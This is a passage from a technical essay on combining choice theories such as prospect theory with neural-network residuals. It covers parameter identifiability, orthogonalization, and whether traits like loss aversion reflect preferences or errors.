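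The measure fails because δ doesn't limit the size of the correction. In the gamble above, the network contributes 6 to the total, and with a δ of 0.01 it could still contribute 6 by outputting 600. Even with a δ of 0.00001, the hybrid was 6.4 points more accurate than prospect theory alone. δ affects how easily training can build up a large correction, so its best value also depends on the length of training and the units of the payoffs.

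### The theory's parameters and robustness

The theory and the network can be trained one after the other or together. In sequential training, the theory's parameters are estimated first and then stay fixed while the network learns, so they keep any distortion caused by mechanisms missing from the theory. Simultaneous training could remove the distortion, but the network might also take over effects that the theory could have explained, which is why Wang and colleagues prefer sequential training. The best hybrids were almost equally accurate either way (57.0% and 56.6% for travel, 89.2% and 88.7% for gambles, 77.6% and 77.3% for delayed payments), so predictive accuracy is little help in deciding how much the theory should explain and how much to leave to the network.

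After the network is added, the theory's parameters no longer describe the whole model. For a 1% rise in bus fares, linear utility predicts a 0.58% fall in the share of people choosing the bus, the hybrid predicts 0.94% and the network predicts 1.84%. The network also learned some implausible curves, including one in which a delayed payment becomes more attractive the longer the wait. The theory makes sensible curves more likely in the hybrid but doesn't guarantee them. Wang and colleagues call the hybrid more interpretable than the theory because it captures richer behaviour, though they concede it is harder to follow.

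They also tested robustness by changing the inputs slightly in whatever direction most damaged the predictions. The hybrids based on linear utility and hyperbolic discounting withstood this better than the networks, but no better than the theories alone. Prospect theory, however, lost accuracy faster than the network did, because its weighting curve is nearly vertical close to zero, so a tiny change in a small probability can greatly change a gamble's value. Its hybrid, with a δ of 0.9, behaved much like the network.

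### Separate variables for theory and network

Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2018), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, protect the theory's parameters by never giving the network the theory's variables. In their learning multinomial logit (L-MNL), the value of an option is

value = theory(x) + network(q)

where x and q have no variables in common. If cost is in x, only the theory can explain the effect of cost, and its weight keeps the usual meaning.

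They tested this on simulated choices in which the true value of an option was −p + 0.5a + 0.5b + q·c. Each of 100 simulations had 1,000 choices for training and 200 for testing. In L-MNL, the theory used p, a and b, and the network used q and c.

| Model | Correct predictions on test choices | Average error in the weight on p | Average error in the ratio of the weights on p and a |
|---|---|---|---|
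| Logit with the true formula | 77% | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| Logit without the product q·c | 66% | 26.7% | 15.5% |
| Logit plus a network, both with all variables | 75% | 60% | 460% |
| L-MNL | 76% | 7.1% | 11.3% |

The model with shared variables predicted almost as well as L-MNL, but its ratio of weights was useless. The value of travel time is one such ratio. Accuracy alone would therefore have given little reason to prefer L-MNL, which had the correct parameters.

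The simulated choices suited L-MNL because p and a did not interact with q and c. L-MNL can't learn that cost matters less to richer people when cost is in the theory and income is in the network, but a network that outputs each person's weights can. Sifringer and colleagues also found that the parameters became biased again when the two sets of variables were strongly correlated.

The separation is especially restrictive for gambles. Prospect theory uses every payoff and probability, which leaves the network only inputs such as the trial number or an option's position on the screen. It could learn that people favour the left-hand option, but not that they worry about the worst outcome more than the theory allows.

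### A residual in the error term

An ordinary logit attributes whatever its formula misses to random error. Wong and Farooq (2019), in *ResLogit*, use a network to model part of that error. The network receives only the values that the theory gives to all the options, and it calculates a correction for each one. With a single layer, the correction for option i is

correction = −ln(1 + exp(Σ cᵢⱼ · Vⱼ))

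where Vⱼ is the theory's value for option j and cᵢⱼ measures how that value affects option i.

Their example is a classic problem for the logit. Someone who values a car and a bus equally takes each half the time. If half the buses are painted red and half blue, the logit counts them as two options and predicts a third for each bus and a third for the car, although the colour should not affect how often the person drives. Wong and Farooq set V to 1 for all three options, c to 1 between the two buses, and every other c to 0. The correction is then −0.693 for the car and −1.313 for each bus, and the predictions become 48% for the car and 26% for each bus.

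On 60,365 journeys that people in Montreal recorded with a smartphone app, ResLogit predicted 76.7% of held-out choices correctly, against 72.0% for the logit. But some weights changed sign. A longer journey made driving more attractive in the logit (0.354) and less attractive in ResLogit (−0.113). Wong and Farooq consider the ResLogit weights more reliable because their standard errors are smaller. However, a small standard error shows only that a weight is estimated precisely within that model, and in ResLogit the weight is only part of a variable's effect, because each option's value also enters the corrections.

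ResLogit can represent similarity and competition between options without the modeller having to group them in advance. It can't treat two gambles differently if the theory gives them the same value, even if only one risks a terrible loss. It also drops the assumption that each option has its own value, which causes the same difficulty for an adviser as context-dependent utility.

All these hybrids share another limit with the ordinary logit. Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling*, point out that a good fit to observed choices doesn't establish how people would respond if someone deliberately changed their circumstances. For example, a rise in income might lead a person to buy a car, which a model will miss if it changes income but holds car ownership fixed.

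### Using the residual to revise a theory

Researchers can also use a network to find where a theory needs a new mechanism, then discard the network. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) propose training a network on a large dataset, finding the problems on which its predictions differ most from the theory's, and looking for what those problems have in common. The researcher adds that feature to the theory, refits the theory and repeats the comparison. Peterson and colleagues developed their mixture of theories in much the same way.

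The comparison is with the network because the observed choices contain noise. On average,

(data − theory)² = (truth − theory)² + noise variance

In a large dataset, the biggest gaps between theory and data are often due to chance. The predictions of a network trained on many similar problems can be closer to the truth about any one problem than the data collected on it.

Agrawal and colleagues applied the method to 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a driverless car should kill. Their starting theory added up the weights of the characters on each side, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. Its predictions differed most from the data on a choice between four humans and four animals, in which 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill the humans. The theory predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. The observed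 figure was never above 25.5% in 44 similar dilemmas, so the 99.4% was probably a data error.

The largest disagreements with the network were more useful. In one dilemma, the theory predicted that 70% of people would kill a human who was crossing illegally rather than swerve into an animal. The network predicted 27%, and the observed figure was 30%. The theory's two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between human and animal, so the researchers added a rule that favours humans over animals. After four rounds of such changes, the theory's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's, and every term was still readable.

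Some of the new terms also held up in new experiments. The revised theory needed an exception for criminals. In a preregistered study where participants chose between saving a person and saving a dog, they saved criminals 11 to 28 percentage points less often than they saved other people.

Two systems from 2026 automate the search for readable mechanisms without using a network's residual as a guide. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, in which language models write theories as short programs, design experiments for which two theories predict different results, recruit participants online and replace the theory that does worse. In the experiments, participants chose between products that several experts had rated, knowing how reliable each expert was. After ten experiments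 with 250 people, AutoCog arrived at a theory in which each extra point on a rating counts for less than the one before.

Jagadish and colleagues tested this on 100 new participants. When one product led 1 to 0 on one rating and the other led 5 to 4 on another, people favoured the product with the 1-to-0 lead 58% of the time (95% confidence interval 54% to 62%). They found much weaker evidence for a second prediction, that the same differences matter less when all the ratings are higher.

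*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) presents DisCo, a system that uses existing data to search for cognitive models. A language model repeatedly rewrites candidate programs, while automatic checks reject invalid ones and remove redundant parameters. In a task where the best of three options kept changing, the standard model explained differences between people by how strongly they reacted to good and bad surprises. DisCo found a model with a single learning rate, in which people differ in how quickly they forget the options they haven't chosen. DisCo's models scored an average of 70.6 or 74.5, depending on the starting point, against 76.1 for the standard model. The score rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters, and lower is better.

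Kwon and colleagues also show that such scores can be misleading. In a planning task, removing both the validity checks and the pruning improved the average score from 221 to 158, but some of the resulting programs broke basic rules, for example by using the choice they were supposed to predict.

### Missing theory or human error

A residual can mean that the theory leaves out something people care about, or that people make mistakes the theory doesn't describe. Scientific regret minimization adds a new term to the theory in either case. Agrawal and colleagues found that participants were more lenient towards children who crossed illegally when no adult was with them, and they explain this as a principle about responsibility. When there was no crossing signal, participants treated men and overweight people in the car's path almost as if they were crossing illegally, but gave women and athletes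 more benefit of the doubt, which the researchers suggest was motivated reasoning. Both patterns improve prediction, and the researchers label them differently because of their own views about what counts as a good reason.

The same ambiguity affects the 6 that the network adds to the value of the 150/100 gamble. An adviser should count the 6 as part of what people want if it reflects enjoyment of the excitement of gambling, but not if it reflects an overestimate of their chance of winning. The hybrid predicts 17% acceptance in both cases, and more choices of the same kind would improve the estimate of the 6 without revealing its cause. Keeping the theory and treating the whole residual as error would not solve the problem, because prospect theory's weighting curve may itself describe a mistake about probabilities.

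## When a residual makes the theory's parameters unidentifiable

Researchers need to know that people's choices determine the value of loss aversion before they ask whether it is a preference or an error. A parameter is identifiable when no two of its values give the same predictions, even if the rest of the model can adjust. Some of prospect theory's parameters barely meet this condition. Adding a flexible network to the theory makes all of them unidentifiable unless the modeller imposes further restrictions.

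### Ties within prospect theory

Under the logistic rule, the acceptance rate depends only on the response sensitivity multiplied by the difference in value. With the 1992 parameters, the 150/100 gamble has a value of −24.2, and a sensitivity of 0.1 gives an acceptance rate of 8%. If every value is ten times as large and the sensitivity is 0.01, the gamble has a value of −242 and the acceptance rate is still 8%. The acceptance rate for every other gamble also stays the same, so no choice data can distinguish the two versions.

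Modellers deal with this by fixing the scale, usually so that a payoff of 1 has a value of 1. Van Maanen and Miletić (2020) point out in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* that many cognitive models are identifiable only up to a scaling constraint. The constraint doesn't make predictions worse, but it makes someone who cares more about every payoff look more consistent.

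The loss-aversion parameter λ has a similar problem when an experiment offers only losses. Every value then contains λ as a factor, so λ affects choices only through its product with the sensitivity, as *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) notes when fitting prospect theory to the choices of language models. For example, when people choose between a sure loss of 30 and an even chance of losing 100, the theory predicts that 80% take the sure loss whether λ is 2.25 and the sensitivity is 0.1, or λ is 1 and the sensitivity is 0.225. Adding gambles that offer only gains helps if we also assume that people are equally consistent about gains and losses. Mixed gambles, which can bring either a gain or a loss, separate λ from the sensitivity because λ changes the weight of the loss relative to the gain. *Theory as data compression* (2026) leaves λ out of its version of prospect theory because its experiments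 include no mixed gambles.

The value curve and the weighting curve can also change together without changing the ranking of gambles that have only one nonzero outcome. The value V of such a gamble is w(p) · v(x). Raising both curves to the same power k turns V into V^k, and the gamble with the higher V also has the higher V^k. The table applies two such powers to the 1992 parameters. Its last two columns give the sure amount that is as good as the gamble.

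| Value of a gain x | Weight of a 50% chance | 50% chance of 100, otherwise nothing | Even chance of 100 or 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x^0.88 | 0.42 | 37.4 | 70.5 |
| x | 0.37 | 37.4 | 68.7 |
| x^0.44 | 0.65 | 37.4 | 80.2 |

The same caution has a very different explanation in each row. In the middle row, each dollar is worth as much as the last, and people are cautious only because they treat a 50% chance as 37%. In the bottom row, they treat the 50% chance as higher than it is, but are cautious because extra dollars matter much less to them as the sum grows.

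The rows can rank gambles with two nonzero outcomes differently, because the value of such a gamble is a sum, and raising each term of a sum to a power is not the same as raising the whole sum. Only the bottom row fits someone who prefers an even chance of 100 or 50 to a sure 75. The top two rows are harder to distinguish because they predict different preferences only when the sure amount is between 68.7 and 70.5. Choice rates for single-prize gambles can also differ between the rows, since the logistic rule uses differences in value and not just rankings. However, an estimate based on those rates is only as good as the assumed rule for noise.

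### How well recovery works

Spektor and Kellen (2018), in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, call a model "sloppy" when a change in one parameter can partly make up for a change in another. Prospect theory's exponent α and the sensitivity s can offset each other in this way. Suppose there is no loss aversion and people weight even chances at 0.5. One person has an α of 1 and an s of 0.1, and another has an α of 0.8 and an s of 0.246. Each has a 73% probability of accepting a gamble with even chances of winning 40 or losing 20. If the gamble is to win 12 or lose 6, the probability is 57% for the first person and 59% for the second, and if it is to win 40 or lose 6, the probabilities are 85% and 86%. It would take thousands of choices to tell these two people apart reliably.

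Spektor and Kellen tested how well λ, α and s could be recovered from a design with only 64 choices, which paired each of eight gains with each of eight losses at even odds. Averaged over all conditions, the true values explained 30% of the variance in the estimates for λ, 11% for α and 2% for s. Estimates of s were therefore almost useless for identifying who chose more consistently.

These figures may be too pessimistic, because the numerical method probably added errors. In one condition, the prior matched the simulated population, so exact calculations would have given 95% intervals for λ that contained the true value 95% of the time. The researchers' intervals contained it only 66% of the time.

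Spektor and Kellen describe an earlier study by Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers in which λ was very hard to recover because changing the exponent for losses had much the same effect. Nilsson and colleagues addressed this by giving gains and losses the same exponent. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2021), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, trace the difficulty to the combination of a value function with a probabilistic choice rule, which many cognitive models share. In their simulations, strong correlations between parameters made it harder to detect differences between groups. Using a different model of noise, such as a constant error rate, reduced the problem, and on two real datasets it could lead to different conclusions about the parameters.

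In real choices, too, a small change in the model can change an individual's estimate. Abburu, Agarwal and Mukherjee (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Loss Aversion Estimates across Modeling Approaches*, compared four ways of estimating the loss-aversion parameter λ for 686 people who accepted or refused even-chance gambles. The median estimates were similar. Two ways of fitting the same simple version of prospect theory ranked individuals almost identically, with a correlation of 0.995, but the correlation between prospect theory and a logistic regression on the gain and the loss was only 0.69.

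The two formulas are nearly the same. The main difference seems to be that the regression also estimates an intercept, a constant inclination to accept or refuse. Another difference is that the prospect-theory fits kept λ below 5. An intercept is about the smallest residual you can add to a theory. If every loss in an experiment is close to 10, adding a constant of −5 lowers the value of an even-chance gamble by almost the same amount as raising λ by 1.

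### Moving loss aversion into the network

A network can reproduce far more than a constant, including part of the theory's own loss term. Suppose the theory values an even chance of winning G or losing L at 0.5 · G − 0.5 · λ · L, and a network adds a residual to that value. With a λ of 2 and no residual, the 150/100 gamble is worth 75 − 100 = −25. With a λ of 1 and a residual of −0.5 · L, it is worth 75 − 50 − 50 = −25. The two models also give every other gamble the same value, so λ can't be identified from choices. *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression* (Rügamer, Kolb and Klein, 2021) describes this problem for any linear model that shares its inputs with a network.

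The argument does not depend on the theory being linear. For any two sets of parameters θ and θ′,

theory(x; θ) + r(x) = theory(x; θ′) + [r(x) + theory(x; θ) − theory(x; θ′)]

Here x is the full description of the gamble and r is the network's residual. The expression in square brackets is a function of x, so a flexible enough network can learn it. Under full prospect theory, lowering λ from 2.25 to 1 raises the value of the 150/100 gamble from −24.2 to 8.5. A residual of −32.7 restores the original value. A network that has learned −1.25 · w⁻(p) · L^0.88, where p is the chance of losing L, will make the corresponding correction for every gamble with one gain and one loss.

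More data would improve the estimate of the total but not of λ. The split between theory and network depends on arbitrary details of training, such as the starting weights, how fast each part learns and when training stops.

### Removing what the theory could have explained

Rügamer and colleagues restore identifiability with orthogonalization. For a given set of gambles, a linear theory can produce only certain lists of values, whatever weights it uses. The method finds the one closest to the network's list of outputs and subtracts it, leaving only the remainder in the network.

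In the following example, the theory has one variable, the size of the possible loss, and training has given it a weight of −1.

| | Loss of 10 | Loss of 20 | Another loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, weight −1 | −10 | −20 | −20 |
| Network | −10 | −30 | −10 |
| Total | −20 | −50 | −30 |
| Theory after correction, weight −2 | −20 | −40 | −40 |
| Network after correction | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Total | −20 | −50 | −30 |

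To find the part of the network's output that the theory could have produced, we multiply each loss by the network's output, add the products, and divide by the sum of the squared losses: (−100 − 600 − 200) / (100 + 400 + 400) = −1. That part is therefore −1 times the loss, and we can move it from the network to the theory without changing the totals. The network's remaining output is orthogonal to the losses, which means that the same sum of products is now zero (0 − 200 + 200).

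In general, the model becomes

values = X · w + (I − P) · u

X has a row for each gamble and a column for each of the theory's variables, w contains the theory's weights, and u lists the network's output for each gamble. Multiplying a list by P gives the closest list that the theory could produce. I is the identity matrix, so multiplying by I − P gives the remainder. Rügamer and colleagues apply I − P to the network's last hidden layer instead, which has the same effect. They prove that the theory's part of this model is identifiable.

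The idea of the proof is short. Suppose that two versions of the model have the same totals:

X · w + r = X · w′ + r′

Both remainders, r and r′, are orthogonal to the theory's variables. Rearranging gives X · (w − w′) = r′ − r. The left side is a list the theory can produce, and the right side is orthogonal to all such lists. Only a list of zeros meets both conditions, so the theory's contribution must be the same in the two versions. The weights must be the same too, as long as none of the theory's variables is a linear combination of the others. For example, if every gain in an experiment were exactly twice the loss, we could not determine the weights on gains and losses separately.

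Rügamer and colleagues originally applied the projection throughout training. Rügamer (2023) showed in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* that this slows training and can damage predictions. Networks usually train on small batches of examples. If a batch has fewer examples than the theory has variables, the theory can produce any list of outputs for that batch, so the projection removes the network's entire contribution. The later version trains the hybrid without the projection and makes the correction once at the end, as in the table. On one benchmark dataset, this reduced the squared error from 113 to 14.

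The correction can make a large difference. In most of Rügamer's simulations, the typical error in the uncorrected weights exceeded 1.5, the average size of the true weights. On airline flight records, the correction changed most of the estimated effects only slightly, but the effects of scheduled departure and arrival times grew.

*A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, Liew and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case in data on human movement. Its model predicted the turning forces at people's joints from motion sensors by combining a deep network with a linear part that researchers could interpret. Before the correction, the linear part showed almost no effect for a sensor on the shin. Afterwards, it showed clear patterns, such as a negative effect of early readings on the forces in the first half of a movement. A linear model without the network scored 0.87, where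 1 is perfect, so the network had absorbed information from the sensors that a linear model could use.

### A convention about shared effects

Orthogonalization makes the split unique by assigning to the theory everything that either part could explain. This is a reasonable convention, but it isn't evidence about how people decide. Suppose someone's true λ is 1, but they also overestimate how bad a loss will feel, which adds −0.5 · L to the value of every even-chance gamble. The corrected model's estimate of λ will be 2, because the overestimate has the same form as loss aversion.

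The corrected weights are the ones a researcher would get by fitting the theory alone to the hybrid's total values. In the table, the best single weight for the totals −20, −50 and −30 is −2. If the theory lacks a mechanism that correlates with its variables, the corrected weights will be distorted in the same way as in an ordinary fit. The weights also depend on which gambles are included. Dropping the last gamble in the table would change the weight to −2.4, and dropping the middle one would change it to −1.6, even though the hybrid's value for each remaining gamble would stay the same.

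Rügamer and colleagues allow curves built by adding fixed pieces in adjustable amounts, so their theorem also covers expected utility theory with a flexible utility function. The values in that theory are sums of those pieces weighted by stated probabilities. The proof does not cover prospect theory, which multiplies two unknown curves together and has an exponent that is not a weight on a fixed variable. As prospect theory's parameters vary, the lists of values it can produce form a curved surface, and the proof requires a flat one.

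A modeller could use the slopes of prospect theory's values with respect to its parameters as the columns of X. This replaces the curved surface with a flat one that touches it at the fitted parameters, so the approximation is good only near them. At an α of 0.88, a gain of 150 is worth 82.2, and the slope with respect to α is about 412. For an α of 0.90, the flat approximation gives 90.5, close to the true 90.9. For an α of 0.5, it gives −74, while the true value is 12.2. So if the network has absorbed a large part of the theory's effect, a single projection of this kind won't return it to the theory correctly. The modeller could instead refit prospect theory to the hybrid's total values and treat the remainder as the residual. That gives a unique split if there is a single best fit, but it follows the same convention and keeps prospect theory's own ties.

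### Other ways to choose a split

Penalizing the size of the residual often produces the same orthogonal split. In a linear model, if the penalty is the sum of the squared residuals over the training gambles, the orthogonal split has the smallest penalty of all splits with the same totals. A heavier penalty also changes the totals and pulls the whole model towards the theory. In the hybrids of Wang and colleagues, δ doesn't limit the residual's size, so it doesn't determine the split. Penalizing the network's weights does determine one, but the result depends on which functions that network can represent with small weights, which is a less relevant standard.

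Fitting the theory first and then freezing it also attributes all shared effects to the theory. Rügamer and colleagues used a milder version to predict apartment rents. They fitted the readable part alone, then used its estimates as the starting point for training the full model. This initially attributes the shared effects to the readable part, but without orthogonalization, further training could still shift them to the network.

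A projection is unnecessary if the theory and the network have separate inputs, as in Sifringer and colleagues' model. As long as the network's inputs don't reveal the theory's, the network can't compute a residual that offsets a change in the theory's parameters, so those parameters are identifiable. For gambles, though, separating the inputs leaves the network little to learn from.

Statisticians face the same problem when they fit computer models of physical systems. They call the residual "model discrepancy" and often give it its own prior distribution, alongside the priors for the model's parameters. Suppose the choices establish beyond doubt that losses count twice as much as gains, and that this factor of 2 is the sum of λ and a contribution from the network. A researcher expects λ to be about 1.5 and the network's contribution to be about zero, each with a standard deviation of 0.5.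 The resulting estimate of λ is 1.75, with a standard deviation of 0.35 that more data on choices will not reduce. If the researcher instead gives the network's contribution a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate becomes 1.98, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The data are the same, so the greater confidence comes entirely from the prior. It is justified only if the researcher knows something about the residual, for instance that it must be zero when a gamble involves no losses.

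Priors about people have a similar weakness. When Spektor and Kellen fitted data from simulated people using a prior taken from a different population, the 95% intervals for λ contained the true value only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for a prior that treated all permitted values as equally likely. *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* reports that using group information made individual estimates considerably more reliable. Some of that improvement may come from pulling everyone's estimates towards the average, which makes them more stable but not necessarily more accurate.

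Spektor and Kellen recommend better experiments over better priors. In a simulated learning task, doubling the number of trials raised the share of variance recovered from 83% to 91% for the learning rate and from 52% to 62% for the sensitivity parameter. Offering four options instead of two improved recovery almost as much without extra trials. For prospect theory, *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* proposes checking in advance how strongly a design's predicted choices respond to each parameter, since the strength of the response differs systematically between designs.

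Under prospect theory alone, a richer experimental design can distinguish parameter values that fit equally well in a simpler one. But no set of gambles can distinguish them once an unrestricted network is added, because the network can offset a change in the parameters on every gamble. The design then helps only if what the network can learn is also limited. For example, if the network's only input is an option's position on the screen, the experimenter can randomize the positions so that they carry no information about the payoffs, and mixed gambles can then determine the loss-aversion parameter λ.

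## Why choices alone do not label a parameter as preference or error

Suppose good experiments have solved the identifiability problem, and a researcher knows one person's parameters exactly. These are the 1992 parameters, with a response sensitivity of 0.1, so the person accepts the 150/100 gamble 8% of the time. An adviser choosing for this person must still decide which parameters describe what the person wants. If loss aversion is a preference, the gamble is worth −24.2 to them, and they are right to refuse it. If it is an error, the adviser should set λ to 1, which raises the gamble's value to 8.5, and accept it. The adviser faces the same question about the other two curves.

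| What the adviser treats as error | Value of the gamble | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −24.2 | Refuse |
| Probability weighting | −23.6 | Refuse |
| Loss aversion | 8.5 | Accept |
| Loss aversion and probability weighting | 12.3 | Accept |
| Both of these and the curvature of utility | 25 | Accept |

The predicted acceptance rate is 8% in every row because relabelling a parameter changes what the person should do but not what they will do. The predictions for every other gamble are also the same across rows, so observing more choices of this kind can't show which row is correct.

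### Rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The person's policy π is the full list of what they do in every situation, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with it if p(R) = π. For the gamble, one compatible pair has a reward function that multiplies losses by 2.25 and a planner that uses this reward unchanged. Another has a reward function that counts losses once and a planner that mistakenly multiplies them by 2.25.

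Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's policy π perfectly. Even so, every reward function is compatible with π, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π. They also apply an earlier result to show that, whatever an assistant does without knowing the reward, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

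The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair, and they find that it favours absurd explanations such as these:

| Reward | Planner | What this implies about someone who refuses the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Always produces π | They want nothing and refuse mechanically |
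| 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | They want to refuse, and never make mistakes |
| −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | They want to accept, and always do the opposite of what they want |

Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. Each of the three pairs in the table needs only π and a few extra lines of code, so all three are close to this minimum. A believable account of the person has to specify more, including how strong each bias is and which departures from the ideal count as biases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that these details make the account longer.

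Another pair of planner and reward is about as simple as the believable one but has the opposite reward. This pair flips the sign of the reward and its planner flips it back, so the behaviour stays the same, but everything the person wanted becomes something they want to avoid.

These results depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest code. But designing it would require already knowing the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages in which short programs can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign.

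Prospect theory assumes that people prefer more money to less, which rules out the absurd pairs of reward and planner. But loss aversion could still be either a preference, in the reward, or an error, in the planner. Simplicity doesn't help choose between these readings, because moving the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 from the reward to the planner hardly changes the length of the program.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless, because people constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them would allow data to settle the rest. A modeller who uses the logistic rule and treats the values in it as the person's own is already making the normative assumption that everything systematic in behaviour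 is preference and only the randomness is error (the first row of the gamble table). Armstrong and Mindermann consider this assumption too strong, since many human errors are systematic.

### Inferring a mistake from choices

A weaker assumption is sometimes enough. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) gives the example of a person who has just seen a coin land heads three times. One bet pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, and the other pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. The person takes the second, although it pays less in total. After three tails they make the mirror-image choice, and before any flips they take whichever bet pays more in total.

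If money is worth the same to this person however the coin lands, they must believe that tails is due. Someone who maximizes average winnings would need to think tails at least 54% likely. Knowing about this false belief makes it possible to interpret less obvious choices. Suppose that after three heads, the person chooses between two bets. The first gives 4 apples for heads and 4 oranges for tails, and the second gives 5 oranges for heads and 5 apples for tails. If they choose the first, they have given up fruit to get oranges on tails, the side they expect, so they like oranges better than apples.

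A theorist could say instead that the person makes no mistake and simply enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin admit that the choices can't refute this explanation. They reject it because a theorist would have to invent such a taste for each case after seeing the choices, whereas the false belief that tails is due predicts new choices.

The method works because a fair coin's known odds provide a standard outside the person's choices. No comparable standard exists for how much a loss should matter to someone, so the method can't be applied directly to λ.

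*Choices, situations, and happiness* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) proves that even a perfectly rational person's choices can't reveal which situations are best for them, because their happiness with an outcome may depend on what else they could have chosen. Choices from a set of options only compare outcomes within that set. If a person were happier by the same amount with everything in one set, they would make the same choices, but that set could become the best one to face. For example, someone who always shares money when they can might enjoy giving, or might give only to avoid guilt and be happier without the opportunity.

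### Discounting suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without hidden preferences. In their framework, option x is better than option y for a person if, roughly, the person never chooses y when x is available. They separate the options from ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but should not affect an adviser's evaluation, such as the default or the order of presentation. If a person's choices between two options conflict across these conditions, the framework leaves the options unranked.

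To reduce the number of unranked options, Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options because of a failure of attention, memory, forecasting or learning. They define a mistake as a choice that was made in one of these suspect situations and is contradicted by choices in other situations. For instance, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left and step in front of a car. They avoid the cars they notice, so nobody concludes that they want to be hit. Asking people which of their choices to respect is not a general way to resolve conflicts, because the answer is another choice that may conflict with the rest.

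Suppose someone with $1,000 refuses the 150/100 gamble but accepts it when the adviser describes it as an even chance of ending up with $1,150 or $900. Bernheim and Rangel's framework then ranks neither option above the other unless there is evidence that one of the descriptions misled them. If they refuse under every description, the framework ranks refusing as better for them, whatever the value of λ. The framework evaluates choices rather than parameters. This is an advantage with a network whose parameters have no meaning, but it leaves open how a modeller should treat a parameter that does have a meaning.

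Noise is also a problem for the framework. Under the logistic rule, people choose each option some of the time, so the definition, taken literally, does not rank any option above another. To apply the definition to someone who accepts the gamble 8% of the time, a modeller must already have judged those acceptances to be errors.

### Purified preferences

In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) treat loss aversion and probability weighting as errors and the utility curve as preference. They take expected utility theory as the right standard for decisions and cumulative prospect theory as the better description of what people do. They fit prospect theory to a person's answers, then set loss aversion to 1, replace the decision weights with the stated probabilities, and keep the utility curve. For the 150/100 gamble, this gives the value of 12.3. The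 procedure could help a doctor who must choose for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent survey answers. In an experiment, it removed the discrepancies between two ways of measuring utility, which is good evidence that prospect theory describes the answers, but not that loss aversion is an error.

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that methods for recovering true preferences from error-prone choices assume a flawless reasoner inside each person, whose choices are distorted by psychological factors. Psychology provides no evidence of this reasoner, and inconsistency alone doesn't show which choice is wrong. If people demand twice as much to sell a mug as they would pay for one, either price could be the mistake.

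Infante and colleagues also question whether probability weighting involves an error. The 1992 curve gives a weight of 0.088 to the step from a 99% chance to certainty, but only 0.009 to the step from 10% to 11%. This can produce choices that violate expected utility theory. But people can choose as if they had a false belief about a probability without having one, since someone who has just read that an outcome has a 1% probability will say so if asked. Infante and colleagues see expected utility theory as an approximation of people's choices, not of the reasoning behind them, so a departure from it need not be a failure of reasoning.

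Better reasoning might not remove the inconsistency either. Infante and colleagues imagine a customer, Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They then suppose that he has unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. If the reasons for cake and for fruit don't settle which is better, Joe can still choose whichever is more prominent without breaking any rule of reasoning. The argument is convincing only where the reasons don't settle the choice. Infante and colleagues accept, for example, that people who pay more than they need to for identical energy are making a mistake.

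The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that Joe evidently prefers fruit if he cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, and that we can say this without assuming a second agent inside him. Infante and colleagues answer in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that regret also depends on context. Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret not bringing enough money to buy it.

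*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which requires a person's attitudes to fit together, however the person arrived at them. This avoids assuming an inner reasoner, but coherence doesn't determine the value of λ. Someone who always weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, measures both from the same reference point, and uses the stated probabilities obeys expected utility theory, with a utility function that has a kink at that point. Their choices become inconsistent only when a new description moves the reference point.

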